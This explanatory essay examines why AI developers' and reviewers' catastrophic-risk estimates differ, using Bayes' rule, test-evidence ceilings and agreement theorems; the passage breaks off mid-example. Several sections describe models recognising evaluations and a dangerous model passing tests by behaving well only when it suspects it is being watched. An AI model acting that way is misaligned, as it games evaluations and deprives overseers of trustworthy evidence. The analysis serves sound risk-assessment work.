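# Why a Developer's AI Catastrophe Estimate Is Lower Than a Reviewer's: Telling Private Evidence, Different Priors and Optimism Apart

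## Why a developer and a reviewer can give different risk figures

Companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to publish assessments of the catastrophic risk those models pose, and outside organisations review some of these assessments. An early example is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it with a review by METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. "Catastrophic" here refers to the most extreme harms, such as the existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives as examples.

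The developer and the reviewer usually see different material, and only the developer sells the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer puts the risk at 0.1% and the reviewer puts it at 2% for the same model and year. Each number is a risk figure, meaning a stated probability that a given AI system contributes to a defined catastrophe within a defined period. If a thousand models each ran for a year, an average of one would contribute to a catastrophe at the developer's figure and twenty at the reviewer's. A regulator or company board that receives both figures has to decide what to make of the difference, and the right decision depends on its cause.

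### Bayes' rule in odds form

In principle each side reaches its figure from two ingredients. One is a prior, the probability a party gives before taking a particular body of evidence into account. The other is the evidence itself. Bayes' rule describes how to combine them, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule is then a multiplication:

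new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In a town where one old house in five has lead pipes, the odds that a given old house has them are 1 to 4 before any test. A test strip turns red in 90% of houses with lead pipes and in 15% of houses without, so a red strip has a likelihood ratio of 90/15, or 6. It raises the odds to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. If the strip stays white, the likelihood ratio is 10/85, and the odds fall to about 1 to 34, a probability of about 3%.

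The reviewer's figure of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and the developer's figure of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1/20 would therefore move anyone from the first figure to the second. Passing a set of safety tests would be evidence of that strength if every safe model passed and only one in twenty dangerous models did, where a "dangerous" model is one that will contribute to a catastrophe within the year.

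### What can produce the gap

The developer and the reviewer may have different events in mind. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, not a statutory one, and addresses the thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. It also distinguishes marginal risk, which its models add to the risk other developers' systems already pose, from absolute risk, which is the risk if the whole industry had similar models and practices. Its section on sabotage, where a model tampers with the organisation that uses it, covers actions that make a later catastrophe more likely. A reviewer who counted only disasters the model directly caused would be estimating something much narrower.

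The period a figure covers also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert estimates of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, a nearly sevenfold difference from the date alone. If definitions explain the whole gap between 0.1% and 2%, the developer and the reviewer can close it without either having to defer or compromise, by restating their figures for the same event and the same year.

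The figures can also differ because of private evidence, meaning results, logs and incident records that one party holds and the other has not seen. Outsiders' access to this evidence varies a good deal. According to Bowman and colleagues, the reviewers of the 2025 pilot saw evidence that was not in the report, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal version of its August report. If the developer and the reviewer both start from 2%, and the developer has sound unpublished results with a likelihood ratio of 1/20, the reviewer should adopt the developer's figure of about 0.1%, because the reviewer would have reached the same figure after seeing those results.

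Having less evidence is a reason to defer to whoever has more, who isn't necessarily the developer. A reviewer may have run its own tests or learned something in confidence from another company. Private evidence can also raise a risk estimate. A developer with records of alarming incidents ought to give a higher figure than an outsider who has never seen them.

If the gap comes from different priors, it makes sense to give a range, from 0.1% to 2%, and state the assumption behind each end. Anthropic's February argument about sabotage, for example, opens with what the company expected before it looked at the new model. It based those expectations on its experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and how hard researchers had found it to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models on purpose. The company calls these expectations "load-bearing" for most of the routes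 to catastrophe it considers. A reviewer could reasonably start from different expectations, for instance by doubting that the good behaviour of weaker models carries over to a stronger one. It is disputed whether two honest people with the same information can keep different priors, and the mathematical results known as agreement theorems bear on that question.

The line between a prior and private evidence isn't fixed, though. Earlier models' behavior informs the prior someone holds before testing a new model, but it is also evidence that an outsider could examine. The more of this evidence the two sides share, the less of the gap between their estimates they can attribute to different priors.

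People with the same prior and the same evidence can also disagree about how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. Much of the published disagreement looks like this. In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers would reject) as "low" and maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who analyses developers' safety documents, read the same report and leaned towards "medium" (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Mowshowitz had expected stronger arguments and became slightly less confident that the risk was low. METR (2026), reviewing the February argument about automated research, likewise disputed Anthropic's interpretation of its survey of how staff use the model.

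Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagreed about how much tests for misalignment show, given that models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's position was that this only partly undermines its tests. Mowshowitz replied that it could undermine them quite a bit, and a lot more if the model is dangerously misaligned. That case matters most because the likelihood ratio of a clean result depends on how often a dangerous model would pass.

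Suppose the developer and the reviewer both start at a 2% risk, and the model passes every test. If the developer thinks a dangerous model would pass 5% of the time, its estimate falls to 0.1%. If the reviewer thinks a dangerous model would notice the test and pass 80% of the time, the reviewer's estimate falls only to 1.6%. This restores most of the original gap, even though they share a prior and all the data. An honest report would again give a range for now, but the range now depends only on how often a dangerous model would pass. Researchers can learn something about that rate by training models to misbehave and running the same tests on them.

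The last cause is incentive-driven optimism, in which the estimator lowers the figure, deliberately or not, because they stand to gain from a low one. Developers can have large sums at stake. Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, had the day before led a public statement criticising the company's risk-taking. When incentives are the cause, the reviewer should discount the developer's figure, and can work out how far by treating the announcement as evidence and applying Bayes' rule. If the company would announce 0.1% whether or not the model was dangerous, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a reviewer at 2% should stay at 2%. If the company would announce 0.1% for a safe model and only sometimes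 for a dangerous one, the announcement is some evidence of safety, but weaker than the same figure from a disinterested party.

A motive to understate risk does not prove bias. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating three months before the share sale, which is some, though not strong, evidence against the crudest charge of bias, because the change followed disclosures of incidents that would have made the old rating hard to defend. Reviewers have interests too. An alarming figure attracts attention, while a reviewer who wants access next time has a reason to be gentle.

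### Why the number alone does not identify the cause

All of these routes can end at exactly the same figure. The table gives five invented developers, each of which announces 0.1%.

| Developer's situation | Prior | Likelihood ratio of its evidence | Probability by Bayes' rule | Announced figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low prior, no useful evidence | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Middling prior, moderate evidence | 0.5% | 1/5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
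| Reviewer's prior, strong evidence | 2% | 1/20 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| High prior, very strong evidence | 20% | 1/250 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer's prior, weak evidence, optimism | 2% | 1/2 | 1% | 0.1% |

The developer in the fourth row started with a risk estimate ten times the reviewer's and lowered it to 0.1% because of the evidence it found. The developer in the first row found no evidence, and its estimate was low from the start. A reviewer who hears only "0.1%" can't tell which of these developers gave the figure. The reviewer should move much closer to it if it came from the fourth developer and the evidence holds up, but should hardly move if it came from the first.

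Discrediting the tests would reveal the difference between these developers. Suppose an audit finds that the test results were worthless as evidence because the questions had leaked into the training data. The first developer's estimate would stay at 0.1%, while the third's would return to 2% and the fourth's to 20%.

The fifth row is probably the most realistic, because it mixes causes. That developer has favourable evidence that halves the risk, but it has also understated the risk by a factor of ten. A reviewer who fully accepts the developer's estimate will be ten times too low, while one who dismisses it as self-interested will be too high by a factor of two, which is a smaller error but still ignores the developer's evidence. To do better, the reviewer needs the developer's prior and the weight it gave each main piece of evidence, as well as its final estimate.

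### How developers state catastrophic risk

As of December 2026, the reviewer's first difficulty is that the leading developers assess risk mostly in words. Bowman and colleagues called the risk from Anthropic's models in the summer of 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". The February 2026 report rated four threats. Sabotage by a model and help with making known chemical or biological weapons were each rated "very low but not negligible". Automated research was rated "very low", and help with novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Neither the summary of findings nor the overall assessment of sabotage gave a probability of catastrophe for these ratings.

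In August Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, attributed the change to increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. In November the rating was still "low" for the company's newest model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with that rating but described the company's risk ratings in general as a matter of "vibes", meaning that staff gather a great deal of data and then make a judgement.

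Mowshowitz pointed out that the August report appears to have no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium". Both 0.1% and 2% could pass for "low". Anthropic wrote in the report's discussion of automated research that it did "not have consensus on a specific likelihood".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after mitigation. It splits each part of that total into the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated. A reader could multiply these factors if they were given as numbers, but the report describes them in words. It calls severe misalignment that is pervasive and still undetected "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

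Suppose for simplicity that such misalignment would cause a catastrophe within the year unless someone stopped it. One reader takes "very unlikely" as 5% and "somewhat likely" as 60%, which leaves a risk of 2%. Another takes them as 0.5% and 80%, which leaves 0.1%. Both readers accept the whole argument, yet their risk figures differ by a factor of 20. Anthropic also rated expected harm, which is not a probability, so a reviewer who estimates the chance of a catastrophe is answering a slightly different question.

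OpenAI sorts its models by what they can do. In September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) is also organised around evaluations for "High" and "Critical" capabilities. To turn a capability level into a risk figure, a reviewer would have to estimate how often a person, or the model unprompted, would put the capability to catastrophic use, and how often the safeguards would fail.

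People inside these companies do give explicit numbers, but for AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. CBS News reports another estimate in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Amodei's 25% is compatible with a "low" rating for Claude because it covers decades and systems that do not exist yet, while the company's ratings cover its current models. A reviewer who wants a number to compare with 2% will probably have to ask for one, at least in Anthropic's case.

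## Measuring the gap and the evidence needed to explain it

Two risk figures are only comparable if they describe the same thing, so a reviewer should start by writing down what each one covers. The table lists what should match, with invented numbers as examples. In each row, a single mismatch raises the figure from 0.1% to about 2%, even though the two sides agree about everything else.

| What should match | A mismatch that would account for the whole gap |
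|---|---|
| Event | The developer counts catastrophes the model carries out itself. The reviewer adds those it only contributes to, which are 19 times as likely. |
| Period | The developer gives the risk for one year, and the reviewer gives it for 20 years at the same yearly rate. |
| Models | The developer covers the models it sells. The reviewer includes an unreleased model that carries 95% of the risk. |
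| Deployment | The developer covers use by its own staff. The reviewer adds customers, who account for 95% of the risk. |
| Safeguards | The developer assumes safeguards that would stop 95% of catastrophes, and the reviewer leaves them out. |
| Mean or median | The developer gives the median of an uncertain estimate, and the reviewer gives the mean. |
| Companies | The developer covers itself. The reviewer covers 20 companies, each with the same independent risk. |

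Published assessments differ in scope. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers catastrophic outcomes substantially enabled by the misaligned actions of one model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. Dividing a four-company figure by four would not give Anthropic's share, because one company with weak controls could account for most of the risk. Anthropic's August rating also covers an internal system, "Model 2", which according to Axios appears to be more powerful than Mythos, and which the company does not plan to release. A reviewer who looked only at products on sale would miss it.

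The same beliefs can produce very different estimates depending on whether a team reports its mean or its median. Suppose a team is 90% sure that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% probability that it is badly wrong and the chance is 19%. Its median estimate is 0.1%. Its mean is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 19%, or about 2%. The mean is the right figure for a decision about a single event, because it is the team's overall probability that the event will happen.

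### Turning words into numbers

A reviewer can't make any of these conversions from a rating such as "very low", and research on how people read such phrases suggests that the reviewer shouldn't guess the number behind it. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands words for medical risks. European drug-labelling rules reserve "rare" for risks between 0.01% and 0.1%. Readers took it to mean 10% on average, and individual answers ranged from 0 to 80%.

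AI reviewers are specialists, but training may not make them much more consistent in how they use probability phrases. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which weather forecasters, who learn fixed numbers for certain phrases, varied as much as anyone once the context changed. Official scales also differ. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20% in the guidelines of the US intelligence agencies and under 10% in those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). "Likely" starts at 60% for NATO and at 66% for the IPCC, according to a comparison in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. Both 0.1% and 2% are "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but on a European drug label 0.1% is "rare" and 2% is "common".

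Readers also tend to overestimate low probabilities when they translate them from words, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. A reviewer who guesses what number the developer meant by "very low" will therefore probably guess too high, and may then try to explain a gap that doesn't exist.

Publishing a table of definitions does little to fix this. Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people sentences from intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. With words alone, the overlap between the readers' ranges and the official ones averaged 32%. A link to the official table, or a note that appeared when readers hovered over the phrase, helped only slightly. Printing the range in brackets beside the phrase worked much better, but still raised the overlap only to 66%.

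Verbal ratings can hide a gap between two estimates or suggest one that doesn't exist. METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though METR might have had 2% in mind and Anthropic 0.1%. Bowman and colleagues gave the models of summer 2025 a nearly identical rating, which doesn't show whether the risk changed between those models and Opus 4.6.

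### Expressing the gap as a ratio of odds

Once the two estimates are comparable, the reviewer can measure the gap between them by dividing their odds. The result is the likelihood ratio the evidence would need to explain the gap, which here is the factor of about 20 worked out earlier. Subtracting the probabilities is a poor measure because equal differences can require very different evidence. Going from 2% to 0.1% and going from 50% to 48.1% are both moves of 1.9 percentage points, but the second requires a likelihood ratio of only 1.08.

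Evidence of this strength had a ratio of 1/20 in the first section. The inverse is easier to use from here on. It measures how strongly the evidence points to safety, so a ratio of 20 divides the odds of catastrophe by 20. Four unrelated results that each halved the odds would have a combined ratio of 16, which is close to 20.

The reviewer's uncertainty makes the size of the gap uncertain. If the reviewer would accept any estimate from 1% to 4%, the gap is a factor of between 10 and 42.

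Private evidence can explain the whole gap only if its likelihood ratio is about 20, counting only evidence the reviewer has not already used. If the reviewer's 2% estimate already reflects the test results in the developer's public report, the developer can't cite those results again to justify the difference. The full factor of 20 would have to come from material the reviewer has never seen.

### How much a clean test can show

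Much of the evidence developers offer consists of tests in which the model did nothing alarming. The ratio for a clean result is

P(clean result if the model is safe) / P(clean result if the model is dangerous)

The top of this fraction can't exceed 1, so the ratio can be high only if the bottom is very small. Suppose a dangerous model has a 0.2 probability of recognising every test and behaving well in all of them. However many tests the developer runs, the bottom never falls below 0.2, so the ratio never rises above 1/0.2, or 5. A ratio of 5 would move the reviewer's odds from 1:49 to 1:245, a probability of about 0.41%. The developer's odds are 1:999, lower by a further factor of about 4, which more clean tests cannot explain.

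Extra tests reach this ceiling quickly. Suppose a dangerous model fails each test 10% of the time if it doesn't recognise the tests. If no model ever recognised a test, thirty clean results would have a ratio of about 24, more than enough to close the gap. With the 0.2 chance of recognition, the same thirty results have a ratio of 4.3. A hundred clean results raise it to 5.0, and further tests don't raise it any more.

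This reasoning predates language models. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, by Bertolino and Strigini, links the trust a program earns by passing its tests to the probability that the tests would expose faults if the program had any.

The ceiling of 5 applies to the published and private tests together, because it comes from a weakness they all share. If the reviewer has already given the published tests a ratio of 4, the private tests can contribute at most a further factor of 5/4, or 1.25, however many there are. That would lower the reviewer's estimate from 2% to 1.6%.

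The 0.2 also has to cover dangerous models that pass without deliberately playing along. Anthropic's threat model for Opus 4.6 includes models that pursue dangerous goals only in some situations, and models that make innocent mistakes when the stakes are high. Either could pass every test without recognising any of them, if the tests never reproduced the situation that triggers the behaviour. The ceiling also drops, from 5 to 4, if safe models produce clean results only 80% of the time. Estimating either probability requires a definition of "clean", but METR found that Anthropic's report lacked one, since the company had not specified how much misbehaviour would be compatible with dangerous goals.

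A developer could get past the ceiling with evidence of another kind. METR (2026) gave some weight to the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. On its own, this is weak evidence about a yearly risk. A model certain to contribute to a catastrophe at some random point in the year would still have a 92% chance of not doing so in the first four weeks, which gives a ratio of 1.08. The ratio would be 2 if half of all dangerous models caused some smaller but noticeable incident in that time. Multiplied by 5, that would give 10 and lower the reviewer's estimate to 0.2%. But multiplying is only valid if the two kinds of evidence fail independently, and here they probably don't. If the models that detect the tests are also the ones that cause no incidents in their first weeks, the combined ratio is still 5.

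### Whether models recognise tests

Language models have been able to recognise some tests since at least 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus remarked during a retrieval task that someone might be testing it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) summarises evidence that by early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet could identify tests of alignment and often work out their precise purpose. When Apollo Research, an evaluation group, tested the model for scheming, it reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs. Later that year Anthropic found that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of being tested rose from 20% at the start of training to 80% at the end.

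Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may recognise more than it writes down, so they asked models directly. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had twelve models judge which were which by answering several questions about each. The score was the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

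A direct question that mentions testing may suggest the idea to the model, and a model trying to hide its ability to recognize tests could answer wrongly. Li and colleagues also had to use public transcripts, which may not resemble any company's real traffic. Examining the models' internal activity avoids the first two problems. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones in all six, with scores above 0.7. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model had so often voiced awareness of being tested that the results were unreliable.

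A model's recognition that it is being tested lowers the value of the test only if it changes what the model does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments that suggest it can. Researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested, and this changed the models' safety-relevant behaviour.

These scores describe single transcripts, whereas the 0.2 in the ceiling calculation is the chance that a dangerous model gets through the entire set of tests. A model that recognised each test independently 90% of the time, and gave itself away in every test it missed, would survive thirty tests only 4% of the time. The ceiling would then be about 24, and the private tests could explain the whole gap. Independence is doubtful, though, since a model that can spot one artificial scenario can probably spot others built the same way. A cautious model could also pass without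 recognising tests reliably, by behaving well whenever it was in doubt and misbehaving only when it was confident that the situation was real. It would miss some opportunities but would seldom be exposed. The published evidence makes 0.2 a reasonable figure to try, but doesn't rule out a much higher or lower one.

### What a long run without failures proves

Even if no model could detect that it was being tested, a figure as low as 0.1% would be hard to support by testing alone. Under the statistical rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. This comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of seeing no failures when the true rate is p, equal to 5% and solving for p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who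 report a series of operations with no complications. For example, thirty-odd operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of nearly 10%.

By this rule, it takes 150 clean trials to bound a rate at 2% and 3,000 to bound it at 0.1%. A developer can easily run 3,000 tests, but each test is one task, whereas a trial of a yearly risk is a year of operation. Three thousand clean tasks bound the rate of misbehaviour per task at 0.1%. If customers then give the model a million tasks, a thousand cases of misbehaviour would be consistent with the tests, which don't measure how many of those cases could end in catastrophe.

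A gap can also arise simply because one person uses the upper limit on a failure rate and the other uses an estimate of it. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent failures, and the developer has run thirty clean trials of each. A reviewer who multiplies the two upper limits gets 10% × 10%, or 1%. Someone who started with no view about either rate, treating every value as equally likely, would expect each to be about 1 in 32, which multiplies to about 0.1%. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the reviewer's caution. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this compounding, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises analysts to be "candid" rather than "conservative". The second paper also cautions that no starting point is neutral, because different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers. Another standard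 prior would halve the 1 in 32.

Engineers met the same difficulty with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer with no prior beliefs who watches a program run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After n years without a failure, the odds of one in the next year are therefore 1 to n. On this evidence alone, supporting the reviewer's estimate of 2% would require 49 years without a catastrophe, and supporting the developer's 0.1% would require 999.

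Testing many copies at once shortens the testing time, but not always by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would take more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They used the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in ten million per hour. Spread over a year of continuous running, the developer's 0.1% is about 1.1 in ten million per hour, just above that threshold, and the reviewer's 2% is far above it.

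An AI developer has two advantages over a maker of flight software. Customers may run many thousands of copies of a model, which quickly builds up experience of ordinary use. And the occasions on which a model could do catastrophic harm are presumably rare, so the developer can simulate them far faster than they would occur. In a similar example from Butler and Finelli, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. But this works only if the simulated occasions are like the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini set the same condition for ordinary software, requiring test cases to be statistically representative of actual use. The condition may be harder to meet for a language model because, unlike flight software, it may be able to notice that an input is a simulation and respond differently.

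Littlewood and Strigini concluded that very strong assurance has to come mostly from what the observer believed beforehand. In their example, someone who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe this before testing starts. They added that such a belief needs a scientific foundation.

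### Working backwards to the prior

If there is a limit to how strong the developer's evidence could be, the reviewer can work backwards with Bayes' rule to calculate what the developer must have believed before seeing it. When the likelihood ratio measures support for safety, the prior odds of catastrophe are the final odds multiplied by that ratio. Statisticians call this reverse-Bayes analysis, and *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the British statistician I. J. Good.

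Good's example, from 1950, was extra-sensory perception. Believers and sceptics will never agree on a prior for it. Suppose someone correctly guesses a series of random digits. Each correct guess is ten times as probable if the person has the power as it is by luck, so three in a row are 1,000 times as probable. Anyone who still thinks luck is the better explanation must have started with odds below 1 to 1,000 that the person has the power. After twenty in a row, those starting odds must have been below 1 to 10²⁰. The calculation shows each side what prior it has to defend, but doesn't settle which side is right.

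The developer's 0.1% estimate corresponds to final odds of 1 to 999. If the strongest evidence it could plausibly hold has a likelihood ratio of 5, its prior odds were about 1 to 200, or 0.5%. The table shows the same calculation for other assumptions about how often a dangerous model would pass everything.

| Chance that a dangerous model passes every test | Highest possible ratio | Reviewer's 2% becomes | Factor left unexplained | Prior the developer needs |
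|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.6% | 16 | 0.12% |
| 50% | 2 | 1.0% | 10 | 0.20% |
| 20% | 5 | 0.41% | 4 | 0.50% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.20% | 2 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.10% | 1 | 2.0% |

Only in the last row would the tests justify an estimate of 0.1% for a developer who started from the reviewer's prior. In the first row, the tests barely change the estimate, so the developer's figure is essentially its prior. The reviewer can fill in this table before seeing any confidential material to find out whether access to the tests could settle the disagreement. The table doesn't show how to handle the factor left over after both sides have shared their evidence.

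Some statisticians object that working backwards makes cheating easy, since a person can pick whatever prior gives the answer they want. Held and colleagues reply that after finding the required prior, the analyst must still ask whether it is plausible given what people already know. A developer that needed a prior of 0.5% should be able to show what supported it before the tests began, ideally with a dated document.

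A record of safe earlier models would not be enough to justify the developer's 0.5%. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n attempts so far. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the method's reliability, the chance that the next attempt fails is 1/(n + 2). Ten safe predecessors would bring that to 1 in 12, or about 8%. Reaching 0.5% would take 198, all closely resembling the new model. The reviewer's 2% would take 48, so a track record can't justify that figure either. Both sides need further grounds, such as evidence that the model lacks the skills a catastrophe would require, or experiments on how dangerous aims arise in training.

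## What agreement theorems say about honest disagreement

Suppose the developer and the reviewer have matched their definitions but still estimate 0.1% and 2%. Each knows the other's figure and considers the other honest and competent. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that under certain assumptions they can't rationally continue to disagree. If two people have the same prior, and their final probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen completely different evidence.

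A persistent gap therefore means that at least one of the assumptions is false. For example, the two sides may have different priors, or one of them may not be candid. Later results in the same line of work can help the reviewer narrow down the cause, though not conclusively.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann's model starts with a list of possible states of the world, each of which describes everything relevant, including what each party has seen. Both parties initially assign the same probabilities to these states, an assumption called a common prior. Each party's evidence divides the states into groups. The party learns which group contains the true state but can't tell the states within that group apart, and it updates its probabilities using Bayes' rule.

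A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two people who witness an event and see each other there have common knowledge of it. According to Aumann, two people who tell each other their probabilities also have common knowledge of them, if they trust each other.

The proof starts with the set of states that remain possible given only what is common knowledge. States that a party cannot tell apart from its evidence form a group, and the set consists of whole groups for both the developer and the reviewer. If the developer's figure of 0.1% is common knowledge, the developer must give 0.1% in each of its groups within the set, so the probability of catastrophe across the whole set is also 0.1%. The same reasoning with the reviewer's groups gives 2%. But the two share a prior, so the set can have only one probability of catastrophe,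 and the two figures cannot both be common knowledge. In a set of 100,000 equally likely states, for example, 100 would have to be catastrophes to give 0.1%, and 2,000 to give 2%.

A developer and a reviewer with the same prior can know each other's figures and still disagree. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives an example with four equally likely states, in which the event happens in states 1 and 4 and the true state is 2. The developer can tell only whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and so gives a probability of 1/2. The reviewer can tell only whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4}, and so gives 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure. But the reviewer can't be sure that the developer knows the reviewer's figure, because the state might be 3, in which case the developer couldn't tell whether that figure was 1/3 or 1.

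The disagreement ends once they start announcing their figures. The reviewer's announcement of 1/3 publicly rules out state 4. In state 3, the developer would then drop to 0, so when the developer stays at 1/2, the reviewer can rule out state 3 and also moves to 1/2. Two organisations that have only read each other's published reports may be in the same position as these two before they announced their figures.

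Real exchanges also fall a little short of common knowledge, because someone may mishear a figure or misjudge what the other side has understood. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, derived a limit on how much disagreement such lapses allow. The limit depends on two proportions: how imperfectly each side can recognise the situation in which the exchange has succeeded, and how often the figures in that situation differ from what they appear to be. If both proportions equal x, the two figures can differ by at most 3x/(1 + x).

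For x = 1%, the bound is about 3 percentage points. This rules out a lasting disagreement between estimates of 30% and 70%, but not one between 0.1% and 2%, which are only 1.9 points apart. Ruling out the second would require x to be below about 0.6%. The bound limits the difference between two probabilities, not the ratio of their odds, so it is much weaker for rare catastrophes than for everyday disputes.

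### Exchanging figures

Aumann's theorem describes the end of a conversation, when neither side has anything left to learn from the other's figure. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that two people will reach the same figure by repeatedly announcing and revising their figures, provided each person's information sorts the possibilities into a finite number of groups. According to *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023), uncertain delays in the messages need not prevent this, even though they stop exact common knowledge from arising.

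Liang works through a case with nine equally likely states, where the event happens only in states 3 and 4. The developer learns only which of the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state, and the reviewer learns only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} does. The true state is 1, so the event will not happen, though neither side knows this.

| Round | Developer announces | Reviewer announces | States still publicly possible |
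|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 |

In the first round, neither side learns anything about the state, because each had already ruled out states 5 to 9. In the second, both repeat their estimates, and the developer's repeated 1/3 shows the reviewer that the state is not 4, even though the exchange looks like a deadlock. If the state had been 4, the developer would have started with {4,5,6}, and the reviewer's announcement of 1/2 would have eliminated 5 and 6. The developer would then have been certain of the event and announced 1. Having ruled out state 4, the reviewer moves to 1/3.

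Liang notes that the process takes fewer steps than the total number of groups, which is six here. But for any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which both sides repeat the same conflicting figures for n − 1 steps and then agree at the nth. A reviewer who gives up after two rounds without progress may therefore be stopping too early.

A figure also conveys less than the evidence behind it. Aumann illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out considering every bias equally likely. One tosses the coin once and gets heads, and the other tosses it once and gets tails, so they put the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. If each knows that the other tossed it only once, they both move to 1/2 as soon as they exchange figures.

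Now suppose each had four tosses, and one got three heads while the other got three tails. Their figures are again 2/3 and 1/3, but if neither knows how many tosses the other had, neither knows how much weight the other's figure deserves. Further rounds would still bring them to agreement, but they would agree sooner if each also said how many tosses it had made. A developer could likewise say how much testing its 0.1% is based on.

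### When agreement hides evidence

Two sides can also agree immediately without having learned anything from each other. Suppose the developer runs one of two monitoring systems, A or B, and a newly discovered flaw disables one of them. Only the developer knows which system it runs, and only the reviewer knows which one the flaw disables. There are four equally likely states:

1. The developer runs A, and the flaw disables A.
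2. The developer runs A, and the flaw disables B.
3. The developer runs B, and the flaw disables A.
4. The developer runs B, and the flaw disables B.

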